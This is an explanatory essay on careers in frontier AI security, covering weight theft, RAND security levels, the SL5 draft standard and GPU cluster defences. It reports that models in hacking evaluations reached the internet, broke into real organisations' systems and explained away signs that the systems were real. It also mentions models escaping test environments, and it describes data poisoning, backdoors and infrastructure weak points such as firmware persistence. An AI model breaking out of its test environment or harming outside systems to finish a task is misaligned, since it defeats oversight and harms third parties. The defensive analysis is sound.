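# Moving from conventional cybersecurity careers into frontier AI security

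## What frontier AI developers protect and who is moving in to protect it

Frontier AI security protects the most capable AI models, and the companies that train them, from theft, tampering and spying. These companies, called frontier AI developers, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They are young, and most of the people they hire for security learned the work at cloud providers, banks, chip makers, corporate IT departments, or defence and intelligence agencies. How much of that experience still applies depends on what attackers could steal.

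### Weights, training and inference

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that does arithmetic with them. The weights start out random. During training, the program takes in some text, predicts the next word or part of a word, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Developers repeat this over trillions of words on a cluster of thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as GPUs) linked by fast networks. A run lasts weeks or months and hardware fails during it, so the training software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and usually of the training state. Further training on sample answers, ratings and checkable tasks then turns the raw predictor into a useful assistant.

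The end product is a set of files. Developers rarely publish the sizes of their best models, but a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. The developer loads copies of the weights into accelerators in many data centres, often ones that a cloud company owns. Customers send requests over the internet and get back only the answers, so they never hold the weights. But the developer now has to protect the weights in the training cluster, in checkpoint storage and on every group of machines that serves the model. Those serving machines need constant access to all of the weights, so the developer can't lock the weights in a vault, as a bank can with a rarely used master key, and still have a product to sell.

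When thieves copy a customer database, the company can warn the people affected, reset passwords and reissue cards, and the thieves can't run the company with what they took. Model weights are different because the file is the product, so anyone who has it and suitable hardware can run the model. Georgakopoulos (2026), in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*, puts the investment behind the most advanced systems in the billions of dollars, money that a thief doesn't have to spend.

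The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards, many of which are separate from the weights. These are programs called classifiers, which check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's latest risk disclosures, the public model Fable 5 and the invitation-only model Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader classifier coverage. Anyone who stole the public model's weights would therefore also have the restricted model's.

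The same post describes an April 2026 incident in which contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software query a model. The key gave them access to the restricted Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. If the contractors had copied the model's weights, Anthropic could not have cut off their access by cancelling a key.

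The difference shouldn't be overstated. Better models arrive every few months, so stolen weights go stale too, probably faster than names and addresses do. A thief would also need a great deal of hardware to serve a frontier model to many users. Weights are also slower to steal than a customer database because the files are much larger, and defenders can use this by limiting outgoing bandwidth. Anthropic described in May 2025 how it controls the bandwidth available to data leaving its systems. At 10 megabits per second, a terabyte takes more than nine days to transfer, while a million customer records of a kilobyte each take less than 15 minutes.

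### What else there is to steal or spoil

Bandwidth limits don't protect algorithms, the security term for the methods behind a model: its design, its training recipe, and the shortcuts that make a training run cheaper. An idea of this kind can fit on a page or in an employee's memory, so a developer can lose it without losing any weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, recounts that in 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about the company's technology.

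Attackers can also steal training data, but the more unusual danger is that they add to it. 80,000 Hours' *AI security*, a career-advice charity's profile of the field, describes how attackers could poison the data by planting material that makes the trained model misbehave when given a certain trigger (a backdoor), perform badly on chosen inputs, or work persistently towards the attacker's goals (a secret loyalty). These attacks compromise the integrity of training without removing any data, so an alarm that watches for outgoing data won't go off, and the developer may then ship the altered model to its customers.

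Unreleased models are a separate concern. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model that it called "Model 2" and had no plans to release. A rival can study a public model by sending it questions, but to study an unreleased one it has to break in or recruit an insider.

Their models' discoveries are a newer asset for AI developers to protect. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). If so, these companies now hold the kind of secrets that intelligence agencies normally keep for themselves, which gives foreign intelligence services a reason to target them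 beyond copying their models.

### Five levels of attacker

The usual yardstick for all this comes from RAND, a US research institute with long ties to national security work. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND defined five security levels. Each one names the kind of attacker that a developer at that level could probably keep from its weights:

- SL1: amateurs, such as a hobbyist who tries known techniques for a few days.
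- SL2: professional but opportunistic attackers, who put moderate effort into a target and move on if it is hard.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates, and insiders who abuse the access their job gives them.
- SL4: the standard operations of the most capable state hacking organisations.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of those same organisations, with years of work and very large budgets behind them.

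The big step is from SL3 to SL4, where the opponent changes from a criminal to a government. At SL5 the opponent is much the same as at SL4 but gives the target higher priority.

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The ratings come from two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify them independently, as Faisal notes. Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the White House National Security Council and has since examined the two developers' security, told the paper on the record that "Anthropic and OpenAI are not even fully at Rand SL-3".

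Anthropic disputed the assessments because RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, since an outsider can easily miss unpublicized controls, and counting them could raise the company's rating from just under SL3 to SL3. It does little to change the SL4 assessment, because Anthropic had already conceded that point.

Anthropic makes the concession in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Its protections for weights follow ASL-3, a standard from its own safety policy. According to ai.rud.is's summary of the relevant appendix, the standard covers cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage, but excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets that higher bar. RAND counts insiders among the attackers that an SL3 developer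 should stop, so a company could fully satisfy ASL-3 and still fall a little short of SL3. That gap may partly explain the assessors' ratings, though nobody has published their reasoning.

Anthropic also expects the job to get harder as new data centres come online at cloud providers with uneven security and models improve attackers' abilities faster than defences mature. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as developers close other routes to a model's abilities, for instance by checking customers' identities more strictly.

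Anthropic wants stronger security than it has. Its current policy names SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The August report, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, contains plans for "moonshot" research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, relays Rosen's view that better protection requires cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can reach. Part of the difficulty is that all of these can slow down research. A newcomer from a defence contractor will recognise these measures, but may not be used to a company that is in a race and whose researchers are accustomed to reaching almost everything.

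### Three meanings of "AI security"

Frontier AI security means protecting the developers that have frontier weights to lose. A job advertisement for an "AI security engineer" may be for different work at a company with no such weights, such as a bank or an insurer. One common meaning of AI security is using AI to defend ordinary computer systems, for example by having a model search a bank's old code for flaws. In an August 2026 open letter, covered in The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026), technology companies argued for making AI widely available for this kind of defence. AI security can also mean securing the AI tools that ordinary companies buy. An insurer with a chatbot, for example, has to make sure that a customer can't get it to reveal someone else's claim. Both are real careers, and probably larger ones at present than frontier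 AI security.

Abbey Chaver, who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, notes that some policymakers now say "AI security" where they used to say "AI safety", which adds to the confusion over the term. Chaver keeps to the classical definition, protecting information systems against unauthorised use. The 80,000 Hours profile goes beyond protecting developers from outsiders. It also covers AI control, meaning safeguards against a model that acts against its developer, and ways of verifying that companies or countries keep agreements about AI. Security overlaps with AI control because a model could in principle copy its own weights out of the developer's systems, and Anthropic lists weight security among its defences against both misbehaving models and thieves.

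### Who is moving in

Five backgrounds supply most of the relevant experience. Cloud security engineers decide which people and programs can reach which machines in a shared data centre, and keep each customer's work separate. Enterprise security staff protect a company's laptops, logins and internal software, and investigate the alerts these produce. Financial security staff detect fraud, divide sensitive actions between two people, and prove to auditors that this division was maintained. Defence and intelligence specialists run classified networks, vet the people who use them, and study how foreign intelligence services operate. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI companies have begun to recruit from US intelligence. Hardware security engineers look for ways to extract secrets from chips and circuit boards, and design the checks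 a machine runs on itself before it starts.

80,000 Hours thinks the move is easier than it looks from outside, because security professionals can pick up the AI context much more easily than AI specialists can quickly learn security. The charity exists partly to persuade people to make such moves, but its description of the work as close to conventional security fits what Anthropic has disclosed. The ten controls on weights that ai.rud.is lists include hardware security keys, network segmentation, two-person approval and hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts, all of which would be familiar to a bank's security team.

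Demand is uneven across the five. Chaver sees the worst shortage in mid-career security engineers from frontier developers, very large cloud companies or national security, along with people who can write standards and people with deep knowledge of machine learning infrastructure and hardware. 80,000 Hours names infrastructure security, verification and hardware. Neither puts enterprise or financial security at the top, even though the controls just mentioned closely resemble a bank's. This may be because both are thinking about the step up to defending against state attackers, which fewer people have practiced, while developers also have to hire people to keep the SL3 controls running.

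Chaver has also tried to count the field. Her estimate, in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, is that about 120 people have worked on significantly advancing it with existential risk in mind, or the equivalent of 40 to 60 working full time. She published it after Open Philanthropy took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, so it is at most about a year old. The count covers five problems:

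- protecting models and algorithms from theft and sabotage;
- controlling who is authorised to use a model, so as to prevent misuse;
- verifying what computation a data centre is running;
- using AI systems for work inside a company without having to trust them;
- preventing, detecting and responding to rogue deployments, in which an AI runs outside its developer's control.

She reached the figure by listing organisations and guessing how many people at each worked on relevant projects. Her ranges for the five problems add up to between 88 and 150, with 120 near the middle. Most of those people work on the first problem, with 30 to 40 protecting weights and algorithms from theft and another 30 to 50 protecting training from sabotage. She estimates that only one to five work on rogue deployments. For comparison, she estimates that 150 to 200 work on securing critical infrastructure against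 AI-assisted attacks.

Chaver calls the investigation relatively shallow and says she probably missed independent and non-public work. The non-public work is a large omission here, because developers' security teams deliberately keep much of their work private. Her figure of 120 is better read as a rough count of people advancing the methods than as the number of security jobs at AI companies, which must be higher.

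## How much of the RAND and Security Level 5 requirements is conventional security

The ten controls on weights that Anthropic lists would look familiar at a bank, but Anthropic is at about SL3. Two documents are detailed enough to check whether the work stays familiar at higher levels: *Securing AI Model Weights*, the RAND report that introduced the five security levels, and a draft standard for SL5 that a non-profit called the SL5 Task Force published in March 2026.

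### RAND's catalogue of attack routes

RAND (2024) is based mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen held senior jobs at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six worked on information security for national security agencies, six were prominent in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialised in insider threats.

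The researchers defined five classes of attacker and listed the ways an attacker might get at a model's weights. They then asked the experts how feasible each route was for each class, and chose security measures to match. They normally listed a route only if they found evidence that someone had used it in a real attack. They included a few on expert testimony, either because the attack was new but likely or because the evidence wasn't public.

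The list has 38 routes in nine categories:

| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a software flaw its maker doesn't know about |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee out of a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Planting a backdoor in a login product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the data |
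| AI-specific routes | 5 | Training another model on the target's answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reading a computer's electromagnetic emissions |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Breaking in with weapons |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Going through a vendor that holds the information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Five of RAND's 38 attack vectors, or 13%, are in the AI-specific category, and even that count may be too high. Two of the five, exploiting flaws in machine learning software and deliberately sabotaging its suppliers, are conventional software attacks. The other three are prompts that make a model run an attacker's code and two ways of copying a model by querying it. However, RAND looked only at the theft of weights and left out data poisoning, which would have raised the AI-specific share.

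RAND expects most security experts to recognise a majority of the attack routes. But it found that some senior experts don't know about certain offensive tools, particularly those that states use, or assume that they can't work. Some of these gaps concern cheap equipment. For example, RAND describes a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device, an attack that is more accessible than many experts realise.

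The experts scored each route from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high), assuming a single operation against an average technology company with basic defences. RAND then assigned each security measure to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the route it blocks. For example, if amateurs, opportunists and criminals all scored 1 on a route and state hackers scored 2, the defence would first appear at SL4. Eight of the 38 routes are feasible only for the two state-level classes of attacker, so most of the catalogue concerns attackers that a bank also has to worry about.

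RAND collected the measures from government guidance, security reports, academic papers and the interviews. One SL3 measure restricts the interfaces to the weights so that software can use the weights but can't freely copy them out. An appendix maps RAND's categories of measures to a framework many corporate security teams already use, the Cybersecurity Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

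The experts mostly agreed about digital attacks and what weaker attackers can do, but disagreed much more about spies, suppliers, physical intrusion and the most capable states. Most thought it very uncertain how feasible the AI-specific attack routes were. So although the AI-specific part of RAND's catalogue is small, that is where experience helps least in judging which attacks are likely.

### From levels to written standards

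A later RAND report defines five matching levels for protecting the methods behind a model, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Another sets out options for who would enforce security requirements, including a government regime for high-risk developers, a programme that authorises developers to supply federal agencies, an industry body that certifies its members, and self-regulation with closer government help.

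RAND also has a standard for SL3. The NIST (2026) programme for a July workshop on AI data centres lists a talk by RAND's Jair Aguirre called "RAND SL3 Standard". SL3 matters more than SL5 for most people now changing careers, because it is the level that OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly haven't quite reached. Public work on the SL5 standard is much further along, and the same session included a presentation on it.

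The SL5 Task Force began in March 2025. A small core team leads a technical group of about 100 people from frontier developers, government security and data-centre companies, and a separate group of executives gives direction. The task force aims to give developers the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and the ability to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft's acknowledgements include Anthropic's deputy security chief, OpenAI's security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, though they may not endorse all of it.

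*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is meant to defend against an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1 billion. Version 0.1 covers only what takes a long time to arrange, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff, so controls were included for their long lead times, whether or not they are new.

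### How the overlay works

The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls that high-security organisations commonly use. NIST leaves blanks in its controls for details that each organisation decides, such as which systems a control covers or how often staff repeat a check. An overlay fills in some of these blanks, adds guidance, and leaves the rest of the catalogue unchanged.

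The control for protected distribution systems is one example. These systems physically guard cables with hardened conduit and alarms. NIST requires an organisation to install one but leaves open which kind, and whether it should prevent eavesdropping, detect tampering, or both. Thiergart and colleagues choose an existing US government specification and require both purposes. Secure government facilities need this protection only for unencrypted traffic, but SL5 goes further and requires it for all traffic, encrypted or not, from the machines that hold the weights once it leaves the secure area.

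A network engineer from a classified programme would know this control well, and would find the SL5 version stricter than usual. The draft doesn't label its controls by how new they are, but the same comparison works for each of them. Three labels are enough:

- **Unchanged:** NIST's wording stands, and the draft only names where the control applies or points to existing government guidance.
- **Tightened:** the draft adds a stricter requirement, or extends the control to equipment that it doesn't normally cover, such as accelerators. The work would still be familiar in another high-security organisation.
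- **AI-specific:** the added requirement would make no sense if the asset weren't a model or its training process.

The draft has 43 controls in ten of NIST's families, and they divide like this:

| Family | Unchanged | Tightened | AI-specific | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Configuration management | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Identification and authentication | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
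| Physical and environmental protection | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Programme management | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Personnel security | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| System and services acquisition | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Supply chain risk management | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| System and communications protection | 2 | 8 | 1 | 11 |
| System and information integrity | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| **All families** | **12** | **25** | **6** | **43** |

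Counting unchanged and tightened controls together, 37 of the 43 are conventional, or 86%.

Most of the unchanged controls are in the two families that cover purchasing. Nine of the 14 controls in those families require little more than following NIST's existing guidance on supply chain risk by keeping an inventory of suppliers, inspecting hardware, and looking for counterfeit parts. The other five add a vetting rule for outside engineers and four requirements for accelerators, such as testing a sample of chips before accepting a delivery.

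The draft tightens the communications family most. It bans external network connections, puts the machines that can read the weights into isolated enclaves, and keeps each enclave inside a single building. It also removes cameras, microphones and wireless devices from secure areas. The two controls it leaves unchanged separate the enclaves from other systems and put encryption devices from two suppliers in series, so that a flaw in one device doesn't expose the link. The National Security Agency already has such a rule.

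In the personnel, programme management and physical control families, the draft requires jobs to be sorted into tiers by sensitivity and secure rooms to be built to intelligence-agency specifications. Only the shielding against electromagnetic leaks is unchanged in these families. The single configuration management control allows only approved, signed code to run next to the model weights, and the single authentication control verifies accelerators' identity before they connect.

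Five of the six AI-specific controls address the risk that outside data contains material designed to corrupt or manipulate a model. Under access control, the developer holds all incoming data in a separate staging area, screens it automatically and has people review what the screening flags. Under system integrity, the developer treats poisoned data as a kind of malware and keeps samples to study. The sixth control is a hardware cap on outbound bandwidth, which works only if the weights are much larger than anything the enclave legitimately needs to send out.

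The result depends a good deal on whether accelerator controls are classified as conventional. Eleven of the tightened controls concern accelerators in whole or in part, with requirements such as tamper protection, secure start-up and memory that the host computer can't read. They count as conventional here because hardware engineers have built such features into other chips for years. Treating all accelerator work as AI-specific would bring the number of AI-specific controls to 17 and lower the conventional share to 60%.

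### What the tally leaves out

The draft's largest omission is the baseline of controls from existing high-security standards. Thiergart and colleagues state that SL5 also needs most of these controls, and they plan to build the full version on Impact Level 6 (IL6). According to the *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online edition of the wider standard, the US Defense Department uses IL6 for cloud providers that handle information classified as secret. IL6 combines several older sets of government controls, all of which cover conventional work like managing accounts, keeping logs and installing updates.

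Those sets run to hundreds of controls. If the finished standard had 400 and only six were AI-specific, the AI-specific share would fall from 14% to 1.5%. The number of AI-specific controls will grow, though, because the draft leaves out measures aimed specifically at a misaligned AI that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out, and a later version is expected to address that threat. The catalogue already has an optional overlay called "AI as Insider Threat". Even so, it would take a great many new AI-specific controls to outnumber the baseline.

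The other problem with the tally is that it counts every control equally, regardless of difficulty. Fitting interlocking doors at each entrance to a secure area, which a building contractor can do, counts the same as detecting adversarial content in training data, which nobody knows how to do reliably. Thiergart and colleagues call this detection an open research problem and write that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries.

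Conventional controls can be as hard to implement as new ones. Signing code so that a machine runs only approved programs is standard practice, so that control counts as a tightened version of a conventional one. But under its guidance, the developer should also prevent an attacker from extracting data by chaining together small operations that are each approved and harmless. Current accelerators have no defence against this, and the draft lists whether the proposed fixes are feasible as an open question. The ban on external connections also counts as a single control, but it would change how everyone at the company works.

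The number of controls also depends on how NIST divides its catalogue. Screening outside data counts as five controls because NIST lists moving data, reviewing it, detecting unwanted content, blocking malware and analysing it separately. A catalogue with broader headings might have had one, and the AI-specific share would have been smaller only because of the grouping. Although the tally gives a fair idea of which professions the draft draws on, it is a poor guide to where the effort will go.

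### Two incidents from 2026

Past failures offer another way to judge the conventional share. If most of the work is conventional, most failures should have causes that a security team elsewhere would recognise. Anthropic disclosed two cases in 2026 with enough detail to compare.

The first is the April breach, in which contractors at data-labelling vendors used an API key to reach Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), citing Anthropic's August Risk Report, says that Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip after the route had been open for several weeks. The contractors took no weights or customer data, and ai.rud.is notes that their access ran through the vendor's environment, not Anthropic's main service.

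The causes were a flaw in a data-collection platform, a credential with more access than the job required, and too little oversight of a supplier. All three occur regularly in other industries. The Next Web also describes a separate failure on the same kind of platform, in which a setting meant for internal use switched off the biological-weapons filters for outside contractors for eleven months, and also switched off the logging that would have revealed it. Anthropic's previous Risk Report, published in February, hadn't considered these platforms as a source of risk, which security teams would call a gap in the asset inventory.

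The usual remedies for the API key incident are to limit what a vendor's credential can access and to send an alert when it is used in an unusual way. Neither has its own entry among the draft's 43 controls, because both belong to the baseline that the draft leaves out.

The second case concerns tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment. The review found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and broken into real organisations' systems. Irregular, an outside evaluation company, had built the test environment. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. They broke in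 using basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, and the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of the report hadn't noticed.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the original search had missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four took place in evaluations built by the same partner, Irregular. Irregular is experienced in frontier security, and the SL5 draft thanks its chief technology officer, among others, so expertise in the hardest threats evidently doesn't prevent a mistake about whether a network is connected.

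Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to a failure of operational security. The company had relied mostly on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. It now wants its partners to check that the environment is sealed before every evaluation and to monitor each run as it happens. The post also lists wider hardening work, mostly begun before the incidents, including blocking outbound traffic from computing clusters by default and reducing the number of accounts with standing access to weights. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Most of these measures would suit any large technology company.

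Some of Anthropic's response goes beyond conventional security. It built a classifier that blocks a model's action when the model seems to be probing for a way out. It also asks partners to have the model try to escape before testing begins and to check that each exercise can be solved, because a model that can't reach its intended target tends to look for another. Anthropic blamed the configuration, but it also blamed the models for explaining away signs that the systems were real and for being willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. An open network connection is an ordinary mistake, but conventional software in that environment wouldn't have looked for something to attack.

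Both cases support the view that conventional lapses matter a great deal, but they are a weak test of what SL5 requires because nobody stole weights in either and no state took part. Disclosed incidents also make ordinary causes look more dominant than they are. The national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public, and RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years.

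### The dispute over the conventional share

Several institutions that write guidance share 80,000 Hours' view that the work is close to conventional security. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, recommends that data centres start with NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems and document where accelerator networks need something different. NIST's (2026) outline for an AI overlay, circulated in January, assumes that an organisation already has a conventional baseline. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic argues that security depends on the weakest link, so it requires getting "a large number of small things right".

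Thiergart and colleagues instead emphasize that some of their requirements are "significant departures from current day standard practice". They also name three problems with large consequences that they haven't solved: whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect adversarial content, and whether encryption can protect long-distance links against the most capable states.

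Vetting and encrypted links are old subjects with established professions, and only the detection of adversarial content is specific to AI. 80,000 Hours and Thiergart and colleagues disagree less than they seem to, because the first describes the kind of work involved and the second how far a company has to take it. They can both be right, since a problem can be entirely conventional even if nobody has solved it well enough to stop a determined state. How familiar the work feels also depends on a newcomer's background, as isolated networks and two-person rules for entering a room are routine in an intelligence agency but rare in an online business.

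Anthropic's experience with isolated networks suggests that the main obstacle is lost productivity. In May 2026 the company was sceptical that such networks were feasible within the next year or two. By October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure how much they would reduce productivity. It had given physical security less attention in these prototypes, and it planned to move some inference into isolated environments soon. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that developers could build very secure sites for running models today with proven technology, if they accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Those restrictions might suit a finished model that serves a government agency, but they would be much harder on researchers who change their code every day.

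By contrast, there is no proven technology for screening training data, so Thiergart and colleagues can only tell developers to use the best tools available and pay for research into better ones.

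## From cloud and supercomputer security to GPU clusters

Nobody knows how to screen training data reliably, but training clusters are closer to what engineers already know how to secure. A cluster consists of thousands of servers on a network fast enough for all of them to work on one calculation. That basic design comes from scientific supercomputers, which research centres use for work such as simulating the climate. Much of the software and the practice of renting out shared machines come from cloud data centres.

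*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares AI data centres with these supercomputers. NIST published the draft on July 27 and took comments until September 25. It covers the computing environment and leaves buildings, power, cooling and staff to a separate project. Guo and Tomlinson list threats and basic recommendations as groundwork for later guidelines, and write that AI data centres lack established security standards of their own.

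In May, NIST (2026) published a security overlay for supercomputers that adapts 60 controls from SP 800-53, the catalogue that the SL5 draft also uses. But the overlay starts from the catalogue's moderate baseline, which suits systems where a breach would do serious rather than catastrophic damage, so it is probably too weak for protecting frontier model weights.

### The four zones

Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data centre into four zones, which they take from NIST's earlier work on supercomputers.

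Researchers and administrators log in through the access zone, where servers called data transfer nodes also move large datasets in and out. A cloud engineer will have built similar systems using identity and access management, which controls which people and programs can use what. If the data centre also serves customers, the zone has an AI gateway, which receives requests for the model, sends them to suitable machines and filters content. Ordinary cloud gateways handle narrower requests. When a banking app requests the balance of account 1234, the gateway can check that the customer owns that account. But a prompt is free text that might contain almost any request, so permission checks on individual objects and functions are often inadequate.

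Administrators work from the management zone, where they configure servers, schedule jobs and collect logs. Cloud engineers already do most of this. Guo and Tomlinson want more logging than in a supercomputer centre, because an AI data centre has more varied users, exchanges more data with outsiders and faces more regulation. Annual audits can't keep up with constantly changing models and data, so they call for automatic records wherever anyone handles the data. They describe keeping these records without slowing training as a challenge, but don't offer a design.

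The computing zone contains the accelerators. Very fast links such as Nvidia's NVLink join the accelerators in a rack, and a network such as InfiniBand, which is common in supercomputers, joins the racks. Cloud engineers know how to run programs in containers, which are packages that share a machine's operating system. They also know how to manage containers with Kubernetes, which places them on machines and restarts them when they fail, and how to segment a network so that an intruder on one machine can't reach the rest. Segmentation is less useful inside a training job, where thousands of machines have to exchange data at every step.

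In the storage zone, a cloud engineer may have an advantage over a supercomputer administrator. Supercomputers rely on parallel file systems, which let thousands of machines read and write the same files at once. AI data centres use these too, but often keep raw data in object storage, the standard type of cloud storage. Access policies and encryption carry over. The new task is deciding how much protection to give raw data, intermediate data and weights, which differ greatly in value.

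Guo and Tomlinson recommend zero trust for the whole data centre. Under this approach, every user, device and program has to prove its identity and permissions continuously, even inside the network. Many cloud companies already work this way. The approach should transfer easily to the access and management zones, but it is harder to apply in the computing zone because of how accelerators exchange data.

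### Traffic that bypasses inspection

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examines where existing standards fail in a data centre that one company owns and uses to train frontier models. It covers SP 800-53, ISO 27001, SOC 2 (an audit scheme many cloud companies go through) and several others. Many of their controls still apply, but the standards were not designed for training clusters. For example, they assume that traffic passes through points where a device can inspect it, which is not true in these clusters.

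In an ordinary network transfer, a program passes its data to the operating system, which applies the firewall rules and sends the data to the network card. The operating system on the receiving machine does the same in reverse, and security software on either machine can monitor the transfer. With remote direct memory access (RDMA), a program first registers an area of memory with its network card and gives the program on the other machine a key to that area. The other machine's card can then read or write the memory without either operating system handling the data.

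Training depends on fast connections between accelerators. Each accelerator processes a share of the data, and all of them must combine their results before the next step, so one slow link holds up the whole cluster. The drawback of these fast connections is that a firewall or monitoring program on the server may detect a connection being set up but not the data moving across it.

An inspection device in the middle of the network wouldn't solve the problem, because there is too much traffic. Accelerators in current clusters commonly have a 400-gigabit-per-second network link each. Ten thousand of them could send four petabits per second, and one link could carry a terabyte of weights in 20 seconds. A bandwidth cap on traffic leaving the building makes the same transfer take days, which helps explain why developers put so much effort into securing the points where data leaves.

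The Foundation for American Innovation warns that monitoring methods from corporate IT may be infeasible at this volume. Guo and Tomlinson suggest watching patterns instead, such as who opens which data and which processes exchange traffic. This seems reasonable for training jobs, which are so repetitive that a machine suddenly contacting another team's job should stand out. But a pattern can show only that something odd happened, so investigators may not be able to tell what an intruder copied.

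The tools for separating customers also change. Ethernet clouds use virtual networks, while InfiniBand uses partition keys, which determine which machines can communicate. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes two neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out accelerators, that got this wrong. One created a new partition for the testers but left the default one active, so the testers could list 532 hostnames and endpoints, some of which revealed other customers' names. At the other, the testers could find 80 machines on the network but couldn't get their own four to reach each other. An engineer who doesn't know InfiniBand can therefore expose customers to each other or stop a customer's own machines from communicating.

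Frontier developers avoid some of this by renting whole machines without the provider's software on them, an arrangement called bare metal. Nanos and colleagues add that developers generally limit the provider to read-only access. These measures remove most neighbours but don't protect against an intruder already inside the developer's own cluster.

Training across several sites, which developers do because one site may not have enough power or cooling for the largest runs, creates another gap. Microsoft, for example, has connected data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta with dedicated fibre. Cloud engineers routinely encrypt links between sites, but these links carry training traffic that has to arrive almost in real time, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers could intercept it. Training across sites also conflicts with the SL5 draft, which keeps each enclave inside a single building.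 A developer that wants both SL5 and the largest possible run would have to resolve that conflict.

### Schedulers and the computers below the operating system

Supercomputer centres usually use Slurm, a job scheduler that queues jobs and starts each one when enough machines are free. Many AI clusters use Slurm too, though Kubernetes is becoming more common. Slurm jobs traditionally run directly on the machine under the user's own account, without the container policies that cloud engineers can enforce with Kubernetes. An attacker who controls either scheduler can start programs across the cluster or stop a running job.

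This gap may shrink. Nvidia has bought SchedMD, the main developer of Slurm, and Red Hat sells a way to run Slurm inside Kubernetes with one set of access rules. Red Hat has a product to promote, but its claim that Slurm and Kubernetes are converging is probably right.

Baseboard management controllers will be less familiar. Each is a small separate computer on a server's motherboard, with its own network connection. Administrators use it to restart the server remotely, change how it starts up, and update its firmware, the built-in software that runs before the operating system. The controller works independently of the operating system, so security software running there can't monitor much of what it does. Malicious firmware can also survive wiping the disks and reinstalling the operating system.

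The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the management network as "Tier-0", the label corporate security teams use for systems whose loss would mean losing everything else. This means the developer isolates the network, restricts who can reach the controllers and vets the firmware suppliers. Nanos and colleagues found that some providers had left their management networks open to tenants.

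Many clusters also contain data processing units, which are network cards with their own processor, memory and operating system. Providers use them to enforce the firewall between tenants. Nvidia's default setting for these cards treats the server's administrator as trusted. On rented bare metal, that administrator is the customer the firewall is supposed to contain. If a customer tampers with a card, the changes can remain after the provider reinstalls the server for the next customer.

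Engineers who have always been cloud customers won't have handled any of this, because Amazon or Google does it for them. Those who worked inside a cloud provider might have. This experience matters because SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* reports a ranking by Lava Labs in which the five most severe risks to AI data centres are all below the operating system. They are hard to detect there and can affect a whole cluster.

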